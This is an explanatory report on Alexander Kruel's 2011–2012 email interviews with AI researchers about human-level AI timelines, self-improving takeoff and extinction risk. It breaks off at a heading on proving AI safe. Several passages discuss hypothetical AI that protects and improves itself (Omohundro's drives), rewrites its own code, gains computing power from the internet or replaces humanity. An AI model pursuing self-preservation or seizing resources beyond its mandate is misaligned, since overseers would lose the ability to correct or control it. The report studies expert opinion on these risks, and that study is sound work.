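# Alexander Kruel's "Q&A with experts on risks from AI" interviews, 2011–2012

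## Who was asked, and how the questions changed

"Q&A with experts on risks from AI" is a series of email interviews that Alexander Kruel began in June 2011. Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, asked researchers in artificial intelligence and related fields when machines would match people, how quickly such machines might then improve themselves, and whether they could cause human extinction. About three dozen people replied, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research.

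Most of the replies appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. According to the wiki article *LessWrong*, the site is based on the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People there argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program might become far more capable than any human, and that its builders would have to make it safe beforehand. This argument was familiar on LessWrong in 2011, and Kruel wanted to know what people who worked on AI for a living thought of it.

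In these interviews, human-level AI means AI that is about as good as people at some range of tasks. Kruel didn't specify the range in his early questions, but later named science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of problems, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. Takeoff is the step from human-level AI to AI far above human ability. Kruel had in mind takeoff through self-modification, in which an AI changes its own program to become more capable. He asked for dates as a 10/50/90 forecast, meaning the years by which the respondent thinks human-level AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Someone who answers 2030/2050/2100 thinks there is an even chance that it will exist by 2050, and a 10% chance that it will come after 2100 or never.

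### Kruel's aims and method

Kruel held no academic post and had no connection with the Institute beyond a few donations. He thought its work was legitimate but parts of its case were weak. In *The Basic AI Drives*, one of the Institute's standard references, Steve Omohundro argues that capable goal-seeking systems will tend to protect and improve themselves. Kruel thought this argument was circular. He was more afraid of hostile people with automated research tools than of an AI with aims of its own. He also admitted that he could not check the technical arguments. He deferred to climate specialists for the same reason, and he meant to side with AI specialists where they disagreed with the Institute, while still giving the Institute's views some weight.

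*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) and later posts open with Kruel's explanation that he was writing to experts "to raise and estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". These two aims can conflict, because a letter that alerts someone to a danger may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. The email template preserved on LessWrong keeps only "estimate". Kruel still counted persuasion among the benefits. He argued that if he wrote to everyone, whoever made a dangerous advance would at least have heard of the risk, and he reported that one professor now intended to research the subject.

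Kruel told recipients in the email that he was not a journalist and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, and he asked for permission to publish. He also listed the people he had already interviewed. The list probably helped him get replies, but it also led later respondents to earlier answers, so the three dozen opinions are not all independent. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, said he had been enjoying the other responses. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, answered in part by agreeing with Pat Hayes, whose replies were already online.

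Kruel posted every answer he had permission to post and asked each person to check the published text. He said he corrected only obvious typos, about two in all, one of which turned out not to be an error.

Kruel posted a draft of a letter to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, on 10 June 2011, according to GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong. GreaterWrong dates the first interview, with the AI researcher Stan Franklin, to the following afternoon. On 13 June Kruel surveyed LessWrong's readers, as one of them had suggested. Schmidhuber's answers are dated 15 June on GreaterWrong, and Legg's followed. Michael Littman, who works on reinforcement learning (training by reward), had his own post in December. From January 2012 Kruel collected replies into four group posts, with three, four, five and ten respondents. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) records that eight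 people's interviews never appeared on LessWrong; Kruel kept those on his own blog.

LessWrong's list has 36 names. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, counts 37. The two also disagree about when the series ended: AI Impacts puts the end in 2012, probably, and Gyrodiot in 2013. The edit history of LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* gives some support to the later year. Its editors added the interviews with the programmer Matt Mahoney and the mathematician Timothy Gowers after a link to a MIRI blog post, and the Institute took that name only in 2013. (An editor may of course have listed an interview some time after Kruel published it.)

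About a dozen of the 36 people listed as experts were researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including Pei Wang and Laurent Orseau. Others came from mainstream AI, and a few from well outside it, such as the statistician Larry Wasserman and the historian Richard Carrier. Not everyone on the list filled in the questionnaire. Alan Bundy, a professor of AI, disputed the assumptions behind the questions instead.

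### Recruitment and refusals

Kruel said he had no well-defined rule for choosing people. He wrote to well-known and highly cited people, people with Wikipedia entries, people who had written papers, and researchers he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning" or AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. He found others through links on their websites and suggestions from readers, and a few people volunteered. He thought his open invitation to suggest names gave some reassurance that he was not cherry-picking.

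This is weak reassurance, because readers of a blog with a strong interest in AGI tend to know AGI researchers, and a search for AIXI finds people who already think about general-purpose agents. Kruel also passed over some obvious candidates because their views were public. He left out Ben Goertzel, a prominent AGI researcher, because "we know what Ben Goertzel thinks". The discussion of the Minsky letter lists eighteen possible targets, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Thomas Metzinger, but none of the eighteen is in the final 36.

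Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never answered. Others wrote back to decline. At the end of the first group post, which has three sets of answers, Kruel printed the replies of eleven people, without their names, who had not answered the questions or did not want their answers published. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with AI: one person's new employer prohibited this kind of exercise, and another was uncomfortable answering for a public audience. One was a roboticist "and not a futurist". One supported asking for probabilities, but only from people well informed about the subject, and did not claim to be one of them. (In private, in a bar, he or she might be more forthcoming.)

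Three of the eleven had views, though, and all were doubtful. The first held that nobody can usefully estimate when human-level AI will arrive and that such an AI would not soon make itself smarter. The second said each answer would need "a little essay" and called the idea of a provably friendly system meaningless. The third thought speculating about AI was a waste of time until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough. None of them appears in any tally of dates or probabilities. If their attitude was common among people who did not reply, the published numbers over-represent people who found the questions sensible, but nobody can work out by how much without a count of the emails Kruel sent.

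In notes on its own later interview series, AI Impacts warned of bias from whom it had contacted and from who had agreed to talk. Kruel's series has both problems, and his respondents had also read one another. A median of the answers describes the people who gave them but is poor evidence about AI researchers in general. These problems affect the written arguments much less, because one informed person is enough to establish that a specialist held a certain objection in 2012, and it hardly matters how Kruel found that person.

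### From the Minsky letter to the new questions

Kruel's draft to Minsky had seven questions, ten references and a passage from the leading AI textbook about how even a chess program might endanger society. Readers criticised it in the comments on *Help: Writing Marvin Minsky* (2011). They said the first question, whether Minsky agreed that AI risks "have to be taken very seriously", was leading, since few people want a stranger to think they don't take risks seriously. They also said that the textbook passage would prime his estimates, that the references were patronising to a man of his standing, and that the draft was too long for a busy professor. Kruel cut it to five questions and dropped the references.

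Kruel asked how likely it was that a human-level AI, or even one below that level, would reach "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or days. One reader objected to the substance of this question, pointing out that the usual argument begins with an AI already above human level and gives it weeks or months, and that the dividing line in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson had mostly been two years. Kruel replied that he hadn't read the debate and had inferred the fast version from other people's opinions, in particular a remark by Goertzel, who was attacking the idea. He kept hours and days in the questionnaire to the end, but later added a third period of under five years.

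The first two group posts used what this report calls the old questions. These began with a 10/50/90 forecast, which the five questions of June had lacked, and came with explanatory remarks. In the remarks on takeoff, respondents were told to imagine a human-level AI with "a 100 GB Internet connection", which Bentley called silly. Kruel added a question about formal theories of ideal AI for the second group post, after a reader, Steve Rayhawk, suggested it. Rayhawk hoped it would act as a "conceptual speed bump" for researchers who could picture only the machine-learning systems they worked on. He conceded that in a scientific survey one would want to test the effect of such a leading question by experiment.

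The term "human-level" caused the most trouble. Hayes rejected it outright, Bentley called it "a largely meaningless phrase", and Nilsson replaced it with his own definition, AI that could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Readers told Kruel to say what he meant by it. His first attempt, which survives in William Uther's interview, was "roughly human-level efficient cross-domain optimization competence", LessWrong jargon that can't have helped anyone outside the site. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, then proposed a shorter list. He cut the question about other existential risks because AI experts were unlikely to be experts on them, and the question about milestones that would put human-level AI within five years because he had seen no useful answers to it. He cut the questions about awareness of AI risk and formal theories of ideal AI simply to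 shorten the list. The new questions, which Kruel used from the third group post on, follow Muehlhauser's six in the same order, with the four named skills in place of "human-level".

Three smaller changes followed. One removed the phrase "provably friendly", which means shown by proof to be safe for people and their values. One reader said they didn't know what it meant even after reading LessWrong's own posts on the subject. Kruel thought this mattered little, because the researchers' interpretations were interesting in themselves, but he gave way and asked instead how important it was to "research risks". The new version is much easier to agree with, because a respondent who thought safety vital but proof impossible might well have said no to the old one.

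The words "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" came from a reader who noticed that "as good as humans" seemed to require an AI that matched people on every skill. With the addition, the phrase makes human ability the minimum. "Within 100 years" came from Kevin Korb, an AI researcher at Monash University, who objected that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1.

| Subject | Five questions, June 2011 | Old questions | New questions, final form |
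|---|---|---|---|
| Date | None | 10/50/90 forecast for "roughly human-level machine intelligence" | 10/50/90 forecast for AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at the four named skills |
| Takeoff | Chance of "massive superhuman intelligence" in hours or days | Same, in hours, days or under five years | Chance of "vastly superhuman capabilities" in the same three periods |
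| Extinction | Chance of "us being wiped out by badly done AI" | Chance of human extinction, given "badly done AI" | Chance of human extinction "within 100 years", given self-modifying AI not proven safe |
| Safety work | Whether to make AI "provably friendly" before solving AGI | Same, plus how much money the problem needs | How important it is to "research risks" before building such AI |
| Other | Awareness of the risk; comparison with other existential risks | Both, plus milestones and, later, formal theories of AI | Difficulty of going beyond human level; whether AI will far outdo people at research |

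A single post can contain different wordings of the questions. Of the ten people in the fourth group post, two answered only the old questions. The other eight got the new ones, but four of them were still asked about "provably friendly" AI and four about researching risks. Kruel added "within 100 years" to the extinction question after he had received Korb's answer, but Korb's answer appears under the revised wording. Pooling the extinction figures therefore mixes estimates for a century with estimates for all time.

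### Complaints from readers and interviewees

Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote under the second group post that the takeoff question in particular was likely to make Kruel look uninformed. He worried that the main effect of such loaded questions might be to leave researchers "less receptive to serious arguments". He advised condensing four of the questions and thinking harder between rounds. Another reader had already made a similar point under the Schmidhuber interview, writing that Nick Bostrom's academic book on the subject was on its way and that it would be a pity if a survey spoiled its reception.

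Other commenters were blunter. One accused Kruel of not understanding the Institute's claims and of writing to researchers "in a style that looks crankish". Kruel answered that he had asked for feedback before writing to anyone, had emailed the Institute several times about how to handle replies, and had never claimed to represent it. Muehlhauser had put the interviews on a list of useful things for volunteers to do. Kruel thought nobody could ask a lot of researchers about this topic without sounding a bit wacky, and that the alternative to asking was to take Yudkowsky's word for everything.

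The quarrel spread to LessWrong's wiki, where someone changed the description of the series to "unreflective, poorly thought-out", a phrase that was later removed. On the wiki page *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel correctly pointed out that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. He also called them "neutral and to the point". That is hard to accept for the old questions, because the phrase "badly done AI" already implies a judgment.

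Some of the damage came from readers. One called Hayes the "most clueless of the bunch". Kruel reported that one person he had approached had enjoyed the discussion, another had concluded that the commenters took him or her for an idiot, and a third, after seeing the comments, was considering not letting Kruel post anything.

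## When the experts expected human-level AI

Twenty of Kruel's 37 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. The medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, which AI Impacts took from a spreadsheet of Muehlhauser's. They also appear in a table of expert surveys in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book. The individual answers are much more scattered than one would expect from that table, where the medians look like the opinion of a profession.

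These are the ten full forecasts from the group posts and three from single interviews, ordered by the year they gave for a 50% chance. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, answered "20/100/200 years", which means 2032, 2112 and 2212 counting from January 2012.

| Respondent | Work | Questions | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | AGI | New | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
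| Monica Anderson | AGI | New | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Abram Demski | AGI (doctoral student) | Old | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
| Shane Legg | AGI | Old | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Eray Ozkural | AGI | New | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Author on AGI and machine ethics | New | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Pei Wang | AGI | New | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Laurent Orseau | AGI | New | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Richard Carrier | History | Old | 2020 | 2040 | 2080 |
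| Nils Nilsson | AI | Old | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Robotics | Old | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Tim Finin | Computer science | Old | 2032 | 2112 | 2212 |
| Kevin Korb | AI | New | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Loosemore, who wanted to model AGI closely on human psychology, gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2025. Nilsson, Rohrer, Finin and Korb all put the chance by that year below 10%. Anderson gave a 90% chance by 2034, while Korb gave only 10% by 2050. These gaps are too large to be ordinary uncertainty. Either some of these people were badly overconfident or they meant different things by "human-level AI", and there is some evidence for both.

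Loosemore's 10% and 90% years were only ten years apart and Anderson's fourteen, which may reflect overconfidence. Demski was more open about his uncertainty, calling his years "unstable under reflection" by a factor of about two because he had doubled and halved them within the past few minutes. Applying that factor to his 50% year gives a range from about 2020 to 2042, which covers the 50% year of every AGI researcher in the table. Legg's estimate was steadier because he had stopped revising it. He later told TIME that he had first made his 2028 prediction more than two decades before.

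Few people explained their dates. Those who expected AI early mostly estimated how long the remaining steps would take. Demski thought that computers able to simulate a human brain would be widely available between 2020 and 2030, that human-level AI would need less computing power than that, and that the software might lag by five to ten years. Orseau hoped for a core AGI by 2025 and allowed five to twenty years after that for engineering and learning. Ozkural expected teaching the system to be the most demanding part. He wrote that even if the right program were certain to exist by 2035, it might need another ten years of training, which matches his estimate of a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2045.

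The doubters looked at the field's record instead. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, said human-level AI always takes longer than people expect. Donald Loveland, who had worked on automated theorem proving, said experts are usually right about what will happen but "terrible in their timing predictions", because they fail to see the obstacles. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that add up the time needed for each step, since they leave out any step nobody has thought of. But it doesn't give a date, because a history of missed deadlines is as compatible with 2050 as with 2200.

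### AGI researchers and everyone else

AI Impacts also classed 27 respondents by type, counting 10 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. The 27 were the 20 people with full forecasts and seven more whose answers had enough detail for a MIRI dataset of predictions. The ten forecasts from the group posts show that the type matters a great deal.

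The ten 50% years are 2020, 2026, 2030, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2050, 2052, 2112 and 2200, with a median of 2031. Six of the ten people were trying to build AGI or writing about it: Wang, Hall, Ozkural, Orseau, Loosemore and Anderson. Their median is 2030, and their latest year is Orseau's 2032. The median for the other four, Rohrer, Finin, Nilsson and Korb, is 2082, and their earliest year is Nilsson's 2050.

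So the pooled figure of 2031 reflects the AGI researchers' answers, because they were six of the ten people counted. If four more people had given the same answers as Rohrer, Finin, Nilsson and Korb, the median of the fourteen would be 2050. AGI researchers would still make up 43% of that sample, compared with 37% of AI Impacts' sample of 27.

If people's line of work had no bearing on the dates they gave, the chance that the four people outside AGI would give the four latest years would be 1 in 210. That is suggestive, but the samples are tiny, and the grouping is a judgement made by someone who already knows the dates. Hall, an independent scientist and author, could reasonably be counted among the others instead, which would lower their median from 2082 to 2052. If Rohrer, who was interested in robots that learn from experience in unstructured surroundings, is counted as an AGI researcher,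 the median for the remaining three rises to 2112. The AGI researchers' median stays at 2030 either way, so only their figure is at all stable.

The wording of the question probably does not explain the gap, even though all six AGI researchers answered the new questions while Rohrer, Finin and Nilsson answered the old ones. In the single interviews, Legg and Demski, who worked on AGI, answered the old questions and gave 2028 and 2027, while Korb answered the new ones and gave the latest year of all. More likely, people who expect AGI within their careers are more inclined to work on it. People who work on it may also know better how close it is, and Kruel's data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

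The thirteen forecasts in the table have medians of 2020, 2030 and 2062, each earlier than AI Impacts' figure for all twenty. If Muehlhauser's spreadsheet includes all thirteen, the other seven people must have generally given later dates. At most ten of the twenty forecasts can be earlier than the group's median of 2035, and eight of the thirteen already are, so no more than two of the seven can have named an earlier year. The seven probably came mostly from outside AGI research, because eight of AI Impacts' ten or so AGI researchers are already in the table.

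### What counted as human-level

Some of the disagreement arose because the experts defined human-level AI differently. Nilsson thought the question needed a separate answer for each component of intelligence, since AI already did better than people at chess, symbolic calculus and many kinds of scheduling. His forecast of 2030/2050/2100 was for AI that could do around 80% of human jobs. He took this definition from an "employment test" he had proposed in an earlier essay as a substitute for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

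Readers on LessWrong mostly liked the test but saw problems with it. Somebody could list "hold this door open" as a job, and if such tasks count, existing machines might already be close to passing. Counting every occupation once gives a trade with one practitioner as much weight as one with millions, while weighting occupations by their number of workers changes the standard as machines take over work and people move to other jobs. Fixing the list of jobs and the number of workers in each at some date would solve most of these problems, but Nilsson's answer to Kruel didn't do so.

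Wang's 2030 refers to something else. By "roughly as good as humans" he meant that the AI would process information on roughly the same principles as a person. He did not expect the same behaviour or the same abilities, because its body, experience and motives would differ. A machine could therefore satisfy Wang and be unable to hold a job, while one that did 80% of human jobs by some alien method would satisfy Nilsson but not Wang. Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, took human-level AI to mean a machine with a body. He expected it to take at least several hundred years, and advised Kruel to try roboticists. (Kruel already had an answer from one: Rohrer, who said 2052.)

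Two respondents gave dates for more than one kind of AI, which helps show how much the definition matters. Anderson gave even odds that a program would understand language as well as a 14-year-old by 2018, and put AI scientists and programmers eight years later. She argued that the hard part of science is reducing a messy situation to a model, and that software that only solves the resulting equations isn't AI. Loveland thought a machine would pass the simplest form of the Turing test in perhaps 20 years. For "full functional replacements for humans" he gave more than 100 years at 50% and 200 years at 90%. His two estimates are at least 80 years apart, more than the 52 years between the medians for AGI researchers and the others.

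Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Loosemore and Korb both answered the new question, which named four skills, but their dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI are 180 years apart.

Hayes, Bentley and Uther gave reasons for rejecting the whole idea of a human level. Hayes, an AI researcher known for work on representing everyday knowledge, argued that intelligence is nothing like sea level, which one can read off a linear scale. Machines had been superhuman in some ways for years and were subhuman, or simply non-human, in others. If Kruel meant an accurate copy of a human being, Hayes's answer was never, since it was probably close to impossible and nobody needed one: "Human beings are not in such short supply". Peter Bentley thought all life on Earth had human-level intelligence in one sense, because every species had evolved for the same length of time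 and coped well in its own niche. An artificial brain would resemble ours only if it went through a similar evolutionary history. William Uther, another AI researcher, objected that intelligence has more than one dimension. Robots could drive about as well as people but could not tidy a child's bedroom. (Neither, he added, could children.)

They were right that there is no single scale, but one can still forecast when machines will do every task in a chosen set at least as well as people, however much better they are at some. Nilsson made the same complaint as Uther and still gave three dates. Uther found automated science a much clearer subject than human-level AGI, but gave no date for either.

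### The people without a forecast

Of the 22 people in the group posts, ten gave a full forecast. These were all six AGI researchers and four of the other sixteen people. The AGI researchers were a minority of those who replied, but they gave most of the full forecasts because they were more willing to give numbers.

Full forecasts became more common after the question dropped "human-level", rising from three of the ten people who answered the old question to seven of the eleven who answered the new one. (Alan Bundy answered neither.) One reader thought the change had improved the answers a lot, but six of the seven full forecasts after the change came from AGI researchers. Among everyone else, three in ten gave a full forecast before the change and one in five after it. This is no evidence that the new wording helped, though the numbers are too small to show that it put people off.

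Some of the twelve didn't know. Hector Levesque, who worked on representing knowledge in AI systems, had "no idea" and said too many factors were involved. Plaisted had no idea either. John Tromp, a computer scientist who studied the game of Go, expected computers to master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime, because he thought science takes too much real-world understanding and social interaction. He refused to predict more than about forty years ahead.

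Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona doubted that anyone wanted a complete, autonomous scientist. Programs had been making modest discoveries since the 1970s, and he expected a few more decades of programs that assist with parts of the work. He had seen attempts at full automation, but considered them demonstrations with little of interest behind them. He thought joint efforts such as Foldit, in which volunteers solve protein-folding puzzles, were more promising. Peter Gacs, who worked on the theory of computation, said that people build machines to complement human abilities, so overtaking people is a side effect. He gave an estimate only for a 90% chance of human-level AI, which he put at least 80 years away. Michael Dyer, who worked on language understanding, thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date, which he remembered as before mid-century, was at least 50 years too early. He gave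 no percentages, because decades can pass between a first breakthrough and a product cheap enough to be common, as with the cell phone.

Four of the twelve said enough to test whether leaving them out biases the median. Their answers imply a 50% year after about 2052 for Tromp, near the end of the century or later for Dyer, after 2112 for Loveland, and several centuries away for Pape. Adding these four to the ten full forecasts moves the median from 2031 to 2051. The exact years don't matter, because all four fall in the later half. Adding them to the thirteen forecasts in the table moves the median from 2030 to 2040.

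That leaves Gacs, who gave a figure only for 90%, and seven people who named no year: Hayes, Bentley, Uther, Levesque, Plaisted, Cohen and Bundy. Without Gacs, the median for the group posts would be 2030 if all seven had privately expected human-level AI before then, and after 2052 if they had all expected it after 2052. Their remarks make late dates much more plausible. Bentley wished the field were on track to create "something as clever as a frog", Cohen called general reasoning "well beyond our grasp", and Uther thought superintelligence was too far off to be urgent. Hayes's "never" applied only to an artificial human, but he gave no hint of expecting anything else soon.

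The missing answers therefore make the median of the group posts roughly twenty years too early as a summary of what the respondents believed. AI Impacts' median of 2035 also leaves out everyone without a full forecast, so it is probably too early as well, though perhaps by less, since AGI researchers make up a smaller share of its sample.

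## What they said about takeoff and extinction

People who expected human-level AI late did not always expect a slow takeoff. Cohen thought general reasoning was far beyond the field's reach, yet he was "quite sure" that a machine able to read and understand would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. Anderson gave even odds of human-level AI by 2026 and a 0.00% chance that it would then make itself vastly superhuman within five years. (One reader would not have given 0.00% even to the universe being 6,000 years old.)

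The table sets the clearest answers on takeoff beside the same people's answers on extinction. Finin wrote decimals, which appear here as percentages.

| Respondent | Takeoff within hours / days / five years | Human extinction through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | Near certainty, unless the design is poor | Rejected the question |
| Nils Nilsson | 5% / 50% / 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | "High for the next few decades" (asked about hours or days only) | "Low for the next few months" |
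| Eray Ozkural | 10% for a thousandfold gain in speed within five years | No figure; depends on the AI's goals |
| Abram Demski | Near zero for all three; 1% / 5% / 90% if the AI gains computing power | 0.1% |
| Tim Finin | 0.01% / 0.01% / 1% | 0.1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero |
| Shane Legg | "Could be very fast, could be impossible" | Maybe 5%, maybe 50%, within about a year of human-level AI |
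| Peter Gacs | Rejected the scenario | Near 1% |
| Paul Cohen | Days to months, once a machine can read and understand | Near zero |
| Donald Loveland | No figure; guessed at some years | 95% "ultimately" |
| Michael Dyer | No answer | No figure; loss of human dominance certain |

### The case for a fast takeoff

Schmidhuber based his confidence on his own group's work, which he described as "almost there". In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he pointed to the Gödel machine, a design he dated to 2003. The program has a formally stated goal and a proof searcher, which looks for mathematical proofs about the program itself. When the searcher proves that a rewrite would serve the goal, given limited computing resources, the machine rewrites itself. The rewrite can replace the proof searcher, so the machine can also improve how it finds improvements.

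Before its first rewrite, the machine can run HSEARCH, an algorithm by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. HSEARCH works through proofs in order of size to find programs that provably solve a given type of problem within a known time, and it spends most of its own time running the best program found so far. On a particular problem x it needs at most about

(1 + ε) · t(x) + c

steps, where t(x) is the time taken by the fastest program that provably solves problems of that type, ε is any positive number, however small, and c is a constant that depends on the type of problem but not on x. Schmidhuber concluded that a blueprint for universal AI already existed, because almost all imaginable problems are big enough to make c negligible.

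The problem is that c is huge. In the comments on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a reader named Manfred pointed out that finding the best program under a megabyte by brute force involves numbers like 2 to the power of a million, which has about 300,000 digits. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, replied that Schmidhuber knew this and liked to present his research "in its sexiest light". Schmidhuber conceded that many real-world problems are small enough for the slowdown to matter. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to expect a useful Gödel machine within decades. Schmidhuber based that expectation on efforts to scale the theory down to ordinary computers, which he thought might soon succeed.

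Loosemore expected something better to follow immediately after a human-level AI, because people could at least raise the clock speed of the parts that matter. A mind running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Hall proposed making 20,000 copies of the AI and organising them like Google or Apple, which he considered an economic problem rather than a technical one. He thought the speed of takeoff would depend on when it began. In 1970 all the world's computers together might just have run one human-equivalent program, and improving itself would have been far beyond it. By 2050 computing would be so cheap that self-improvement would probably be trivial.

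### The case against

Hayes said that nobody had ever demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense. Machines could learn, but learning makes a machine or a person "more informed, but not more intelligent". The Gödel machine is an answer in principle, because it can rewrite the part of itself that does the learning, but it existed only on paper, so Hayes was right about demonstrations. His argument doesn't affect Loosemore's or Hall's, though, because a faster machine, or 20,000 of them, can get more done without any change in how each one thinks.

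Uther asked whether a research lab with 50 people has above-human intelligence and, if so, why labs hadn't designed ever smarter labs until there was a "research lab singularity". One person who declined an interview similarly noted that many people with human-level intelligence had worked on AI for a long time without producing even one artificial human. Hall's copies are a partial answer, because a lab cannot duplicate its best researcher overnight. But Hall also thought that much of science is limited by a lack of experiments and data rather than intelligence, and 20,000 copies would still have to wait for the results. Uther accepted that machines smarter than people would make faster progress, but he doubted that it would be massively faster in the short term.

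Orseau compared the problem to copying a human brain onto a computer and then trying to make it vastly better. He expected slow progress, because natural selection would probably have found any easy improvement to the software, and the hardware would improve only at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. This is a good argument about copied brains but a weaker one about other designs, because evolution also had to fit the brain into a skull and keep it fed, which doesn't limit a data centre in the same way. Korb distinguished between the two cases. He put the chance of takeoff at about 0% if people reached AGI by recording a brain in fine detail, but thought runaway improvement would follow if they got there through better design.

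Ozkural had a more mathematical objection to relying on speed. He argued that an exponential increase in computing speed may bring only a linear increase in intelligence, if intelligence means the complexity of the solutions a system can find. Suppose an AI finds solutions by trying every possible program. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so each doubling of speed lets it search programs one bit longer, and a thousandfold gain buys about ten bits. Ozkural told readers to take this measure with a grain of salt, and rightly, since a human-level AI that thought only by exhaustive search would never have reached human level. Even so, he gave a thousandfold gain in speed within five years a probability of only 10%, because of physical bottlenecks. He expected better computers alone to make the AI 20 to 30 times faster in that time. (This requires speed to double about once a year, which is quick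 even for Moore's law.)

He also described the feedback loop that could make takeoff fast, which Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, had set out in 1985. AIs smarter than the whole computer science community would speed up computer design, which would make the AIs smarter. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule that out, as Ozkural said, but they leave a lot of room above human level.

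Much of the disagreement was about the effect of extra computing power, and Demski gave separate estimates with and without it. Without it, he thought a human-level AI might become superhuman within five years but not massively so, because it would keep gaining knowledge while its hardware stayed the same. If it copied itself or otherwise gained computing power, his estimate of the chance that it would become massively superhuman within five years rose from near zero to 90%. Legg suspected that the people who understood the first human-level AI would scale it up, and that it would start improving itself only after that. He did not know how fast this would go, because even ideal algorithms might get sharply diminishing returns from more computing power.

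### Estimates of extinction

Kruel asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built a self-modifying AI not proven safe, but many people did not answer that conditional question. Someone who gave such an AI a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it did, should have answered 50%.

Cohen answered "near zero" "from where I sit today", partly because people might destroy their universities before anyone could build intelligent machines, which is an argument about whether the AI will exist. Tromp answered only for his own lifetime. Plaisted expected people to be worried enough to take safeguards, and Orseau thought the risk "pretty low" as long as people took it seriously, so both set aside the question's premise that the builders would be careless. Gacs, who answered the question as Kruel meant it, expected people to lose their leading role to machines but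 thought they would then be too unimportant to be worth eradicating.

Loveland and Gacs largely agreed, despite answering 95% and 1%. Loveland thought that AI of any kind, well made or not, would lead to superior artificial minds that eventually replace humans, but he gave no date and considered people safe from an AI takeover this century. Gacs's question covered only 100 years. Dyer thought every civilisation that survives its own weapons will build synthetic minds, partly because biological creatures are badly suited to long space voyages. Humans would then survive only if "our robot masters" kept some of them around.

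Legg was one of the few to give a high figure for the near term. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He put the chance of the latter at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the top risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Hayes was more worried about global warming, Nilsson about terrorists with nuclear weapons and Rohrer about new variants of existing viruses and bacteria.

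Demski listed five conditions for a disaster and gave each a rough probability: the AI has long-term goals of its own (0.1), nobody has socialised it (0.1), it finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9), its goal is very bad for humans (0.5) and it has no equally capable peers (0.1). The product is 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to extinction. (His first version included an extra 0.1, which a reader spotted.) If the three guesses of 0.1 were each 0.3, the product would be 27 times as large, or about 1.2%. Demski was suspicious of the method, because anyone who looks for factors that reduce a risk and multiplies them together will get a small number. His estimate was also lower than his previous ones, although he had tried harder then to argue the risk away.

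Nilsson's figures puzzled readers. He gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2100, a 90% chance that it would become superhuman within five years, and a 0.01% chance of extinction. The first two figures imply an 81% chance of superhuman AI this century, ignoring the few cases in which takeoff would run past 2100. If 0.01% was his overall chance of extinction this century, the chance given a takeoff can be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.81, or about 1 in 8,000. If 0.01% was already conditional on a takeoff, the risk he saw was about as small. Either way, he was remarkably confident that machines far more capable than people would not wipe them out.

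Nilsson's view makes more sense given how he defined his terms. He measured both human-level and superhuman intelligence by his employment test, in which AI does around 80% of human jobs. On this reading, his takeoff is a rapid improvement in machines that do people's work and need no goals beyond it. One reader suggested that an office-supply bot's goal would be to fill orders for paperclips, not to maximise the number in existence. Nilsson also wanted spending on safety to grow as AGI came closer, so he may have assumed that people would have dealt with most of the danger by then.

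### Could anyone prove an AI safe?

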